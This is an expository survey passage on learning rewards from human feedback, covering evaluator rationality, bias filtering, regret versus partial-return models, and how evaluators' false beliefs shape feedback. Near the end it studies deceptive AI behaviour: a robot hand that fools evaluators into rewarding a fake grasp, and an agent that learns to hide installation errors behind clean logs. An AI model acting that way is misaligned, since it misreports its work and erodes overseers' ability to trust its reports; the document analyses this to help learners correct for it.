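In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards from Multiple Feedback Types*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) estimate a separate β for each type of feedback. They give a person a known reward function, such as points for squares of different colours, and ask for feedback based on it. They then choose the β that makes this feedback most probable. For example, if someone picks the better of two options 60% of the time when it is worth 1 point more, the estimated β is ln(0.60/0.40) ≈ 0.4.

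Fitting β can partly compensate for biases that the noisy-rational model does not describe. In simulations, it reduced the harm from short-sightedness and fixation on the most intense moments of an experience, but it did not help with optimism. The best β for an optimist varied between reward functions, so a value measured on one task did not carry over to the next. Even where fitting helped, a learner given the true bias often did much better.

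Ghosal and colleagues also tried the method on seven real people, who gave comparisons and demonstrated routes with slippery controls. Fitting β improved inference from the demonstrations but made little difference for the comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The study was small, and its calibration relied on people adopting an invented reward function, which is easier to do for coloured squares than for poems.

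Horter and colleagues go further and give each comparison its own β. A language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability D that the answer the evaluator chose reflects a cognitive bias. On the larger of their two datasets, they then set

$$\beta = \operatorname{logistic}\big(30\,(0.40 - D)\big)$$

This works almost like a switch. At D = 0.33, β is about 0.9, and at D = 0.47 it is about 0.1.

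A single β can only stretch or shrink the inferred reward gap, but several different ones can reverse it. Suppose that three labels favour a biased answer and one favours the unbiased answer. With β = 1 for all four, the best fit is the gap at which people choose the biased answer 75% of the time, which is ln 3 ≈ +1.10 in its favour. Now set β to 0.1 for the three biased labels and 0.9 for the other one. The best-fitting gap g is the one that maximises

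$$\operatorname{logistic}(0.1\,g)^3 \times \operatorname{logistic}(-0.9\,g)$$

and it is about −1.68, so the unbiased answer wins. Starting from a gap of zero, the three biased labels together pull with a strength of 3 × 0.1 = 0.3, while the single unbiased label pulls with a strength of 0.9.

This method filters suspicious feedback without modelling how the evaluator produced it, so strictly speaking it is no longer a forward model. Because β depends on which answer the evaluator chose, a gap of −1.68 gives the biased answer a 46% chance of winning and the unbiased answer an 82% chance. No evaluator could behave this way, because the two chances add up to 128%.

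The evaluators who choose the confident answer A over B 73% of the time show the difference. If the judge flags every choice of A, the same two values of β produce a gap of about −1.8, whatever the true bonus for confidence. Subtracting a known bonus instead gives a gap that depends on the size of the bonus. Filtering can therefore discard evidence of A's real merits along with the bias.

Horter and colleagues tested their method on questions designed to trigger 29 biases. They trained a reward model on labels that favoured the biased answer in various proportions, then used it to train a language model. Before this training, the language model had answered 42.4% of the questions correctly.

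| Biased labels for each unbiased one | Correct with β fixed at 1 | Correct with β varied |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

With three biased labels for every unbiased one, fixing β at 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 produced the same collapse, and setting β at random for each question did no better.

The result also depended on what the judge assessed. On the smaller dataset, 54.6% of the trained model's answers were correct when the judge scored the chosen answer for bias, compared with 9.4% when the judge scored only whether the question invited bias. The second method gives less weight to everyone who answers a question that invites bias, including people whose answers are unbiased.

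The biased labels were simulated, so these results do not show how well the method would work with real evaluators. Horter and colleagues took questions whose correct answers they knew and marked the biased answer as preferred in proportions they chose. On the larger dataset, they also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find the biases on which the judge tended to pick the wrong answer, and reversed the judge's scores for those biases.

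The improvement depended heavily on how often the judge correctly identified the biased answer. For the 21 biases where it did so more than 85% of the time, the share of correct answers was over 80 percentage points higher than with a fixed β. For the four where it did so less than 55% of the time, the improvement was at most 1 point. This is unsurprising because each question offered one correct and one biased answer, so identifying the biased answer also revealed the correct one.

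Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule what people say they prefer risks paternalism. They say they do this only where long-running psychological research has found people's choices to be less rational. That defence is strongest for questions with an agreed right answer, such as the Linda problem. A choice between two poems has no such answer, so a judge would have to decide which of a person's tastes are mistakes.

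### Do real evaluators reward confidence?

To correct for a bonus for confident answers, developers need to know that real evaluators give one and how large it is. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) provides direct evidence that confidence affects people's judgement. The researchers had language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or cautious. One group of crowdworkers scored the answers' overall quality, another marked errors, and a third rated how assertive the answers sounded. The researchers also checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

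The crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did. The shortfall was larger for assertive answers and smaller for cautious ones. Crowdworkers reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, whereas the researchers found fewer in the cautious ones. Cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. Since the task was to find false statements, the crowdworkers seem to have been mistaken rather than expressing a taste for confident prose. However, this conclusion relies on the researchers' own labels, which they acknowledge are not strictly unbiased.

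The size of the bonus is less clear. Assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality scores, but Hosking and colleagues note that they can't tell which causes which. Assertive answers may be better, or people may perceive good answers as more assertive. Even if assertiveness caused the whole correlation, some of it could reflect what people like. The study supports including a bonus for confidence in the model, but it doesn't show how much to subtract.

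Hosking and colleagues also found that Llama 2 13B, a model trained on a large amount of human preference data, sounded more assertive than other models of the same quality. This would happen if its reward model had given answers higher scores for sounding confident, though they call this evidence preliminary.

*Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024) found almost no relationship between how assertive a model sounds and how sure it is. The correlation between the assertiveness of a model's explanations, as scored by an automatic measure, and the model's internal certainty was only 0.064. The automatic scores had a correlation of 0.55 with people's ratings of assertiveness, so they captured much of what readers perceive. Evaluators who treat a confident tone as a sign that the model is sure of its answer are therefore relying on a very poor signal, and even a model that is sure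 can be wrong.

Other features of an answer may combine to affect how people judge it. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) used a public dataset of human comparisons from Anthropic and gave reward models extra information about each answer's length, its toxicity, whether it refused the request and how closely it matched the prompt. The models' scores for telling preferred answers from rejected ones rose from below 0.74 to as much as 0.84, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Each feature had only a weak effect by itself, but combinations influenced the learned reward. If confidence works in the same way, evaluators might give a larger bonus for confidence to a long answer than to a short one, and subtracting the same amount from both would leave part of the bias in place.

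## Do people judge a stretch of behaviour by its results or by how good its decisions were?

Evaluators usually see a robot or a game-playing program only partway through its task. Developers show them pairs of short clips, or *segments*, and ask which behaviour is better. To learn from the answers, developers must assume either that people judge only what happened in the clip or that they also consider what it was likely to lead to. This is the best-developed test of rival models of judgement so far, because researchers have worked out what could be learned in theory under each model and compared both models with people's choices.

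### Two ways to score a clip

The usual assumption is that people compare *partial returns*, the sums of the rewards collected within each segment. If G₁ and G₂ are the partial returns of two segments and β = 1, then

$$P(1 \text{ preferred to } 2) = \operatorname{logistic}(G_1 - G_2)$$

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people compare regret instead. Let V be the most reward that anyone could still collect from a given position. When actions have predictable results, a segment's regret is the amount by which it reduced the best achievable total:

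$$\text{regret} = V_{\text{start}} - (G + V_{\text{end}}), \qquad P(1 \text{ preferred to } 2) = \operatorname{logistic}(\text{regret}_2 - \text{regret}_1)$$

Suppose each step loses 1 point and reaching the goal earns 10, so someone five steps away can still earn 10 − 5 = 5 points. Two segments start five steps from the goal. One moves two steps closer and the other moves two steps further away.

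| | Two steps closer | Two steps further away |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −2 | −2 |
| Best achievable from the end | 7 | 3 |
| Regret | 5 − (−2 + 7) = 0 | 5 − (−2 + 3) = 4 |

The partial-return model predicts that people will split 50:50. The regret model predicts that 98% will choose the segment that moves closer.

The models can also rank two segments in opposite orders. Knox and colleagues imagine one car speeding towards a brick wall that it has not yet hit, and another that escapes a crash with a scrape. The first car has the higher partial return, because the scrape is penalised and the first car has lost nothing yet. But the first car also has much higher regret, because it can no longer avoid a crash.

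Under the regret model, people judge each action by its expected consequences when outcomes depend partly on chance. Someone who buys a lottery ticket and wins has a high partial return, but still has positive regret if the ticket was a bad bet.

### What unlimited comparisons would reveal

Knox and colleagues prove that if people choose by regret, unlimited comparisons of every possible pair of segments identify a reward function under which the right policies are best. A segment has zero regret if every action in it is a best one, and positive regret otherwise, so the segments people rank highest contain only best actions. Any reward function that reproduces people's choices must rank the same segments highest, so it makes the same actions best.

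The proof doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because it assumes that people judge by regret, which fixes the planner in advance. It also guarantees only that the best policies can be identified, not the full ranking of policies.

Partial return offers no such guarantee, and Knox and colleagues describe three situations in which it fails.

In the first case, people never make mistakes. Suppose a gamble either wins a prize or loses 10, with equal probability, and the alternative is a safe option worth 0. People who compare partial returns without error prefer winning to the safe option, and the safe option to losing. These comparisons are the same whether the prize is 9 or 11, so a learner can't infer from them whether to take the gamble, which is worth −0.5 on average with the smaller prize and +0.5 with the larger one. Random errors can reveal how far apart the options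 are, but this didn't always help in simulations. When a gamble paid either 1,000 or −50, a learner with 3,000 noisy comparisons based on partial return didn't find a near-optimal policy in any of ten grids, while a learner with regret-based comparisons found one in all ten.

Partial return also fails when the agent's actions affect how soon a task ends. Adding 2 to the reward for every step turns a penalty of 1 into a reward of 1. Both segments in the table then have a partial return of +2, so the model still predicts a 50:50 split. But an agent rewarded 1 per step will do best by wandering forever instead of reaching the goal.

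The last failure occurs when each segment contains only one action. The discount factor has no effect on the partial return of a single action, so we can't infer from these comparisons how people discount the future. Skalse and Abate showed that a wrong discount factor can reverse the inferred ranking of policies.

### Fifty people and a delivery van

To find out which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues recruited 143 subjects on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. The subjects judged how a delivery van drove on a 10-by-10 grid. The van gained 50 points for reaching its destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep, and either event ended the trip. Each move lost it 1 point on ordinary road and 2 on brick. It also gained 1 point for driving over a coin and lost 1 for hitting a roadblock.

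The experimenters presented these rewards as sums of money and told subjects to maximise the van's profit. Subjects practised driving on maps that each taught one or two of the rules, then drove twice on the map used in the study. They then compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-move segments. Because the experimenters had set the reward function, they could calculate the partial return and regret of every segment.

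The researchers removed 58 subjects who scored poorly on a test of the rules and 35 who had at least once preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. This left 50 subjects and 1,812 preferences. The filtering probably helped the regret model, which assumes that evaluators understand the task well enough to recognise good driving.

Knox and colleagues scored each model by its average loss, which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the choices people made. They also fitted a more flexible model that could give any weight to the partial return and to the best achievable reward from the segment's start and end.

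| Model | Weight on start | Weight on partial return | Weight on end | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Partial return | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.620 |
| Regret | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0.573 |
| Fitted to the choices | −0.53 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.548 |

The regret model improves on guessing by 0.120, the partial return model by 0.073 and the fitted model by 0.145. The fitted weights show that regret did better than partial return because people cared about where a segment ended almost as much as about the rewards within it. But they gave its starting point only about half the weight that regret requires, so the regret model is closer to how they judged but not exactly right.

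The experimenters deliberately included many pairs on which the two models disagree. This makes the comparison more informative, but the difference between the models could be smaller on the clips developers would normally show.

The study also can't show whether people would prefer a sensible gamble that lost to a foolish one that won, because every move on its map had a predictable result. It does show that people consider a segment's prospects as well as its rewards. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either way, depending on their training and how the question is presented. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) investigates such training, which is part of the question *Is it easier to change how people give feedback*.

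### The policies learned from these choices

Better predictions matter mainly if they lead to better behaviour. Knox and colleagues therefore used each model to learn a reward function from the human choices, then worked out the best policy under that function. They scored the policies on a scale where 0 is the performance of random driving and 1 is the best possible.

With the first 1,437 preferences, the regret model's policy scored 0.999 and the partial-return model's scored −12.7. The researchers then collected more comparisons, chosen specifically to help the partial-return model, and both models produced near-optimal policies with the full dataset. When the researchers divided the data into sets of roughly 20 to 90 preferences, the regret model produced near-optimal policies more often.

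The score of −12.7 is weaker evidence against partial return as a description of people than it looks. The extra data included segments in which the trip ended early, and removing only these brought the score back to −12.7. Such segments help to show whether an additional move is good or bad, which comparisons of equally long segments do not settle. In simulations where the evaluators judged by partial return, a partial-return learner also did worse without these segments. The loss figures are therefore better evidence than the score about how people judge.

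Assuming regret is also risky when a developer is unsure how people judge behaviour. Knox and colleagues simulated evaluators who followed one model and a learner that assumed the other. The learner did better when it wrongly assumed partial return than when it wrongly assumed regret.

### Mistaking advantage for reward

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) explains why systems trained on the assumption that people judge by partial return have worked so well, even if that assumption is wrong. It works out what such a system learns from regret-based choices.

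An action's *optimal advantage* is the change it makes to the best achievable total. It is zero for a best action and negative for any other. In the example, a step towards the goal has an advantage of 0, and a step away has an advantage of −2 because it has a reward of −1 and leaves the person one step further from the goal. A segment's regret is the sum of its advantages with the sign reversed, so the regret model has the same form as the partial-return model, with advantages in place of rewards. If people judge by regret, a learner that assumes partial return will therefore infer the advantages and treat them as rewards.

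| | True reward | What the learner takes for the reward |
|---|---|---|
| A step towards the goal | −1 | 0 |
| A step away from the goal | −1 | −2 |

Mistaking advantages for rewards often does no harm. If the best action in every position scores exactly 0, the highest possible total is 0, and an agent achieves it by always taking a best action. The best policies are therefore the same as under the true reward function, whatever the discount factor. The mistake can even speed up training, because each step's score immediately shows whether the step was good. In simulations, agents learned faster from inferred advantages than from the true rewards.

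Comparisons of equally long segments don't establish that the best actions score 0. Suppose the learner's scores are all 1.5 too high, so a step towards the goal scores +1.5 and a step away scores −0.5. An agent that steps back and forth gains 1 point per round trip, so it will do this forever. If every such loop has a negative total, the agent will instead try to finish, even when it would be better to keep the task running.

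Knox and colleagues used the best loop's total to predict when treating advantages as rewards would do better or worse than taking the highest-scoring action at each step. The two methods performed differently in 75 of 1,080 simulated runs, and the prediction was right in 73 of them. Including segments that continue after the task ends, with a reward of 0 from then on, moved the scores of the best actions closer to 0 but didn't fully remove the problem.

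Learned advantages can also mislead an agent if its surroundings change. Suppose a new wall blocks the direct route, and the only way around begins with two steps away from the goal. Under the true reward function, the nine-step detour is worth 10 − 9 = 1, which is better than never arriving. Under the learned scores, the detour totals −4, while pushing against the wall scores 0 because the learner still treats it as a step towards the goal.

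### What this implies for language models

For a language model such as ChatGPT, each segment is usually a single response. Developers train the model to give the highest-scoring response at each turn regardless of later turns, which amounts to setting the discount factor to 0. Knox and colleagues point out that this has no obvious justification if the scores are rewards, because a good response now might lead to a worse conversation later.

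If evaluators judge by regret, the same procedure also makes sense. The scores are then advantages, which already include each response's effect on the rest of the conversation, so the system should choose the highest-scoring response at every turn.

For example, a user might ask a vague question about tax. One response guesses which country the user lives in, and another asks. The second gives no information yet, but an evaluator who thinks ahead may prefer it. Its score then depends on the evaluator's forecast of the conversation, and could be wrong if the forecast is wrong.

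The distinction matters if developers add up scores over a whole conversation. If they treat advantages as rewards, the system could gain by prolonging the conversation when every acceptable response scores above 0, or by ending it when acceptable responses score below 0. This is the same problem as the loops in the grid, and Knox and colleagues warn that training often introduces an arbitrary bias towards or against finishing.

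The choice between the models makes no difference for a finished answer with no further conversation, because two segments that start in the same place, run to the end and involve no luck differ by the same amount in regret as in partial return. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) compares complete runs partly for this reason, although using complete runs makes it harder to tell which action deserves the credit. Neither model removes the bonus for confident answers.

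The regret interpretation of language-model training is also only an interpretation so far. The evidence that people judge by regret comes from a delivery game in which they had learned the rewards beforehand, whereas people who evaluate conversations are not given reward values to learn.

### What the evaluator and the learner have to know

The regret model assumes that evaluators can recognise the best course of action. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that this is less realistic for less expert evaluators. They designed the delivery game so that bad driving was easy to spot but the best route was often hard to find, and the regret model still predicted choices better. This is some evidence that the model works even when evaluators' knowledge is imperfect, but a chess beginner watching a grandmaster sacrifice a queen knows much less than the evaluators in this study did.

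The learner also has to calculate the best achievable total under every reward function it considers. Knox and colleagues approximated this in the delivery game by combining policies they had already computed for 70 other reward functions. The calculation would be far harder for a language model. A learner can avoid it by learning the advantages directly, but this does not produce a reward function that developers can use in a different environment.

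Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, object that the regret model does not separate what people want from what they believe. They imagine a person who wants a robot to reach treasure and wrongly thinks that leaving the grid on the left brings the robot back on the right. This person prefers a clip in which the robot heads left. A learner that assumes the person judges by regret, and correctly models the left edge as a dead end, will infer that the person values being at the left edge.

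Their alternative is the *bootstrapped return*, which adds the person's own forecast of future reward, F, to the partial return:

$$P(1 \text{ preferred to } 2) = \operatorname{logistic}\big((G_1 + F_1) - (G_2 + F_2)\big)$$

The learner uses people's choices to estimate both the rewards and people's forecasts, which can be wrong. It can separate the two because a position's reward counts whenever a segment passes through it, while its forecast counts only if the segment ends there. When two segments end in the same place, the forecasts cancel and the choice depends only on the rewards. In the treasure example, the learner attributes the appeal of the left edge to the person's forecast.

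Marklund and Van Roy also work out which learners, given unlimited comparisons, would recover what people want. Their tasks never end, so adding a constant to every reward doesn't change which behaviour is best.

| How people choose | Learner assumes partial return | Learner assumes regret | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| By partial return | Yes | Not always | Yes |
| By regret, with correct beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
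| By regret, with wrong beliefs | No | No | No |
| By bootstrapped return | Not always | Not always | Yes |

The bootstrapped return does at least as well as the alternatives in every row, but it needs a lot of data. In a simulated 25-square grid, the learner needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce its typical error to 0.1, on a scale where rewards run from 0 to 1. The learner recovered the same reward function from two simulated people who wanted the same thing but had different beliefs about the walls. Comparing segments that ended in the same square made learning faster.

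Marklund and Van Roy tested only simulated people, but the weights from the delivery game allow a rough check. If forecasts are correct, the weight on the segment's start is 0 under the bootstrapped return and −1 under regret. The fitted weight was −0.53. The earlier grid, where each step has a reward of −1 and reaching the goal has a reward of 10, illustrates the difference between bootstrapped return and regret. Clip X starts eight steps from the goal and moves two steps closer. Clip Y starts three steps from the goal and moves two steps further away.

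| Model | Share predicted to choose X |
|---|---|
| Partial return | 50% |
| Regret | 98% |
| Bootstrapped return | 27% |
| Weights fitted in the delivery game | 64% |

X shows better decisions, but Y ends closer to the goal. The fitted weights suggest that people consider both to some extent. Knox and colleagues also tried the bootstrapped return with correct forecasts on their human data, and it never produced near-optimal policies more often than regret did. Marklund and Van Roy suggest that their model could include a term for the starting point, which would help it match the people in the delivery game more closely.

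Later papers have adopted parts of both models. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses the bootstrapped return, while *SP3O* (2026) proposes a model between partial return and regret that includes future prospects without making all of regret's assumptions. Both *SP3O* and *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* cite Knox and colleagues' work as a reason not to rely on partial returns for short segments. No independent replication seems to have appeared, so the human evidence still comes largely from 50 people judging a van on one map.

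## How do evaluators' beliefs about the AI and its world enter their feedback?

People give feedback on what they think happened and what they expect to happen next. If they are wrong about either, their feedback can look strange even when what they want is ordinary. The person who praised a robot for heading into a dead end did so because they wanted treasure and misunderstood the map.

In general, an evaluator values an option x at

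$$v(x) = \sum_k p(k \mid x)\, r(k)$$

where r(k) is how much she wants outcome k, and p(k | x) is the probability she gives it if x is chosen. Her feedback depends on both. A learner that fills in the true probabilities when hers are different will push the discrepancy into r, and the theory of misspecification shows that this can reverse the inferred ranking. Two recent experiments test whether beliefs affect real people's feedback, and a theoretical paper works out when a learner could correct for them.

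### What the AI is able to do

Suppose a self-driving car can merge through a narrow gap or wait. Merging safely gains 5 points, crashing loses 20 and waiting gains 1.

| Evaluator's belief that the car would merge safely | Expected value of merging | Preferred action |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 4.5 | Merge |
| 70% | −2.5 | Wait |

Both evaluators want the same things. But a learner that assumes they both expect flawless driving will infer that the second one dislikes merging.

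The regret model makes this assumption, because it judges an action by the best that anyone could achieve afterwards. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, propose that people also consider what this particular agent can do. For two actions a and b in the same situation, the idea amounts to

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \operatorname{logistic}\big(Q_B(a) - Q_B(b)\big)$$

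where Q_B(a) is the total reward the evaluator expects if the agent takes action a and then carries on as well as she believes it can. If she believes the agent is perfect, this is the regret model again.

In a study with human participants, beliefs about what an AI agent could do significantly affected people's preferences, and simple interventions were enough to influence those beliefs. What developers tell evaluators about an agent could therefore change the feedback they get, even if the agent's behaviour stays the same.

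Dandekar and colleagues also ask what evaluators ought to believe about the agent. In simulations, assuming a perfect agent was often worse than having beliefs that matched what the agent could do. Evaluators who assume a perfect agent favour the actions that are best in principle, even if the agent can't carry them out reliably. If the car merges safely 70% of the time, evaluators who think it is perfect will teach it to merge, which loses 2.5 points on average, when waiting would have gained 1.

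Their theory limits the damage from mistaken beliefs. If δ measures the mismatch between the evaluator's beliefs and the ideal ones, the learned policy falls short by at most

$$\frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

where γ is the discount factor. The limit is 10δ when γ is 0.9 and 100δ when it is 0.99, because an error that recurs at every step adds up to δ(1 + γ + γ² + …). For tasks that run over many steps, beliefs therefore have to be very accurate before the guarantee means much.

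Matching beliefs to abilities is also harder when the abilities are changing. In the example, merging is the better choice once the car succeeds more than 84% of the time. If evaluators correctly judged that an early version succeeds 70% of the time, their preferences would discourage a later version that succeeds 98% of the time from merging.

### How the world works

An evaluator can judge the agent correctly and still be wrong about its surroundings. Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026), in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, tested whether such mistakes affect evaluators' feedback. Their 211 participants, nearly all from Arizona State University, helped plan routes for an elf that had to cross a grid to reach a cookie without falling into a hole.

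The experimenters randomly gave each participant maps covered in either grass or ice, then randomly chose one of two texts for the participant to read. One said the ground was stable and the edges of the holes were completely safe. The other said the ground was extremely slippery and sloped towards the holes. Participants never saw Elfie walk a planned route, so they couldn't discover whether the text was true.

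After reading the text, participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely Elfie was to slip on a route beside the holes. They then played three games in random order, with five scored rounds of each.

- In the comparison game, they chose between two routes.
- In the correction game, they dragged points on a planned route to change it.
- In the off-switch game, they placed obstacles that stopped Elfie's plan and made her replan from there. This is a looser version of a stop command, since the trip still continued.

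Shaheen and colleagues scored the feedback by how close the resulting routes were to the best ones for slippery ground, as opposed to the best ones for stable ground. In computing the best routes, they subtracted 1 point for each step and 100 for falling into a hole. On slippery ground, anyone stepping on a tile beside a hole had a one-in-three chance of slipping into it. Each such step therefore loses about 33 points on average, which justifies a long detour. If the ground is actually stable, a learner that assumes the participant knows this has to infer from feedback that favours the detour that she dislikes walking beside holes or likes long routes.

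To test whether the texts changed feedback by changing beliefs, the researchers used *mediation analysis*, which here divides the text's effect on feedback into a part that passes through the slipping rating and a part that does not. The first part is the text's effect on the slipping rating, multiplied by how much feedback changes with that rating when the text is held fixed. Effects below are in standard deviations, with 95% intervals in brackets.

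| | Grass maps | Ice maps |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the danger text on the slipping rating | 1.33 | 0.92 |
| Change in feedback per unit of the rating | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| Effect of the text on feedback through the rating | 0.59 (0.29 to 0.92) | 0.33 (0.15 to 0.55) |
| Remaining effect of the text on feedback | 0.48 | 0.66 |

The text's total effect on feedback was about one standard deviation on both kinds of map. The rating mediated roughly half of this effect on grass maps and a third on ice maps, though the difference between the two indirect effects was not significant.

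The researchers estimated these effects across all three games together, then tested whether the effects varied by game. They did not differ significantly between comparisons, corrections and off-switch interventions. This suggests that developers can't avoid the effects of evaluators' false beliefs by switching from one kind of feedback to another, though it doesn't prove that the effects are equal.

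The total effect is the firmest result, because the experimenters assigned the texts at random. Dividing that effect into two parts is less certain, because the ratings weren't randomly assigned. A participant who hates the thought of Elfie falling might give a high slipping rating and also choose cautious routes, so the rating would partly measure what the participant wants. Shaheen and colleagues reduced this problem by adjusting for participants' ratings and route choices from before they read the text. The remaining effect is also hard to interpret. Some participants may have done what they thought the text called for, although it described the ground and gave no instructions about routes, or a single rating from 1 to 5 may be too crude to capture the whole change in belief.

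The texts were also blunter than most real misconceptions, and Shaheen and colleagues acknowledge that beliefs about a car in traffic, for example, may be subtler. Evaluators could correct some mistakes by watching the agent act, but an evaluator who never lets Elfie near an edge won't learn that the edge is safe.

Gong and Zhang (2020), whose work the experiment supports, built a learner that estimates both a person's reward function and their beliefs about how actions lead to outcomes. They found that ignoring false beliefs could lead a learner to infer the opposite of what the person wanted.

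### What the AI did out of sight

Evaluators can also be wrong about what has already happened. In a 2017 OpenAI experiment, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but evaluators thought it was holding the ball and rewarded it. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes that a learner should treat such feedback as a response to the behaviour the evaluators believed they saw. The learner would then correctly infer that they value grasping the ball.

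The same problem arises when an AI agent installs software and the evaluator sees only the log. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) includes a case in which an installation produces no output, and the evaluator has to guess whether the agent hid an error message. Suppose she values a successful installation at 3, a hidden failure at −5 and an honest report of a minor error at 1. If she thinks a clean log means success 90% of the time, she values a clean log at

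$$0.9 \times 3 + 0.1 \times (-5) = 2.2$$

and prefers it to the honest report. If clean logs really mean success only 40% of the time, their average value to her is 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × (−5) = −1.8, and she would be better off with the honest report.

Her 90% estimate may once have been accurate. But a learner that takes her ratings at face value gives every clean log a score of 2.2, including those that hide a failure. An agent trained on these scores gains 1.2 points each time it hides a minor error instead of reporting it, so it learns to hide more errors, and clean logs become less reliable.

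Now suppose the learner knows that she believes success is 90% likely. If s is the value of success and f the value of a hidden failure, then 0.9s + 0.1f = 2.2. Many pairs of values satisfy this equation.

| Success, s | Hidden failure, f | Her value for a clean log | Its real average value at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −5 | 2.2 | −1.8 |
| 2.5 | −0.5 | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.2 | 3.2 |

In the bottom row, she likes hidden failures more than successes. To rule this out, the learner needs feedback on something she has different beliefs about. For example, it could show her a log with an independent test result that convinces her the installation worked. She values this log at 3, so s = 3 and f = (2.2 − 2.7)/0.1 = −5. The learner has now recovered how much she dislikes hidden failures without showing her one that she recognised. It can then use the true rate of 40% to work out that she would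 prefer the honest report.

The learner's inference depends on how accurately it estimates her belief. The inferences below use the same two ratings but assume other values for that belief.

| Assumed belief that a clean log means success | Inferred value of a hidden failure | Inferred average value of a clean log at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | −13 | −6.6 |
| 90% (correct) | −5 | −1.8 |
| 80% | −1 | 0.6 |
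| 70% | 0.33 | 1.4 |

The learner still correctly ranks the honest report first if it assumes 80%, but not if it assumes 70%. Errors in her ratings also matter. She thinks hidden failures are rare, so they contribute little to her rating of a clean log, and an error of 0.1 in that rating therefore changes the inferred value of a hidden failure by one point.

### When a belief model is enough

Lang and Forré generalise this reasoning by describing behaviour in terms of *features*, which are the things the evaluator cares about. These could be successes and hidden failures, or the scariness of a children's story. Let t_k(ξ) be how strongly feature k is really present in behaviour ξ, let b_k(o) be how strongly she believes it to be present after observing o, and let w_k be how much she wants it. Then

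$$\text{her feedback on } o = \sum_k b_k(o)\, w_k, \qquad \text{true value of } \xi = \sum_k t_k(\xi)\, w_k$$

A *belief model* specifies the features, how they relate to real behaviour, what the evaluator believes about them and any limits on what she might want. The learner is given this model and her feedback, and has to infer the weights w_k.

Ambiguity remains if some permitted change in the weights would alter the true value of some behaviour without changing any of her feedback. With feedback on only the clean log, the learner could add 1 to the value of success and subtract 9 from the value of a hidden failure, and her feedback would stay the same because 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0. Lang and Forré call a belief model *complete* if no such ambiguity remains. They prove that a model is complete whenever the true features of every possible behaviour are a weighted sum of the features she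 believes are present in the things she observes. In the example, a hidden failure equals ten clean logs minus nine verified ones, so its value is 10 × 2.2 − 9 × 3 = −5, as before.

This condition can hold even if the evaluator misjudges some things. In one of their examples, she reviews four pieces of code and misses a security vulnerability in one of them. Because she never believes she is looking at a vulnerability, her feedback contains no information about how much she dislikes them, and a learner could even infer that she likes them. Adding a fifth piece of code with a vulnerability she notices removes the ambiguity, even though she still misses the other one. So she has to notice each kind of problem at least occasionally, and the learner has to know when she doesn't.

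Prior knowledge can replace some feedback. In another example, a learner needs a child's ratings of four stories to work out how much she likes four features. Three ratings are enough if the learner starts with the information that the child likes scary stories exactly as much as she dislikes moral lessons.

### Covering an evaluator's beliefs with a richer model

Nobody has a list of the features a real evaluator uses, so Lang and Forré ask when a learner can work with a different list. One belief model *covers* another if, for any wants the second can express, the first has some set of weights that gives the same true values and the same feedback. If the learner's model is complete and covers the evaluator's real one, the learner will infer the right values for all behaviour without knowing how she thinks.

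For example, a learner might distinguish failed drivers from failed libraries, while the evaluator treats both simply as hidden failures. The learner's model covers hers, because it can give both kinds of failure a value of −5. But the extra detail adds ambiguity. If she thinks each kind occurs behind 5% of clean logs, values of −10 and 0 would also produce her rating of 2.2. To rule these out, the learner would need more varied feedback or to know that she treats the two failures alike. Lang and Forré prove that a covering model is always at least as ambiguous as the one it covers, so adding features is safer only if the feedback is varied enough to resolve the ambiguity they add.

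They suggest building a covering model from *foundation models*, the large general-purpose networks behind systems such as ChatGPT. One version of a capable model would process the full record of what an AI did, and its internal activations would serve as the true features. A second version would process only what the evaluator saw, and its activations would represent her beliefs. The learner would find the weights that best predict her feedback from the second version's activations, then apply the same weights to the first version's.

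The proposal relies on each human concept being representable as a weighted sum of the model's activations. There is a good deal of evidence that many concepts are represented this way, including work with sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features that people can interpret. However, the first version would also have to recognise every feature that matters to the evaluator, such as whether a mathematical proof is correct.

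Making the second version share her mistakes is harder, and Lang and Forré call this the most speculative part. Their simplest option is to use the same model for both and hide from the second whatever the evaluator couldn't see. This could work for the software log if she understands everything on the screen. It wouldn't work for the missed vulnerability, which was in plain view. For such cases, they suggest prompting the model to think like a typical human evaluator, or using a copy from earlier in its training, when it was less capable.

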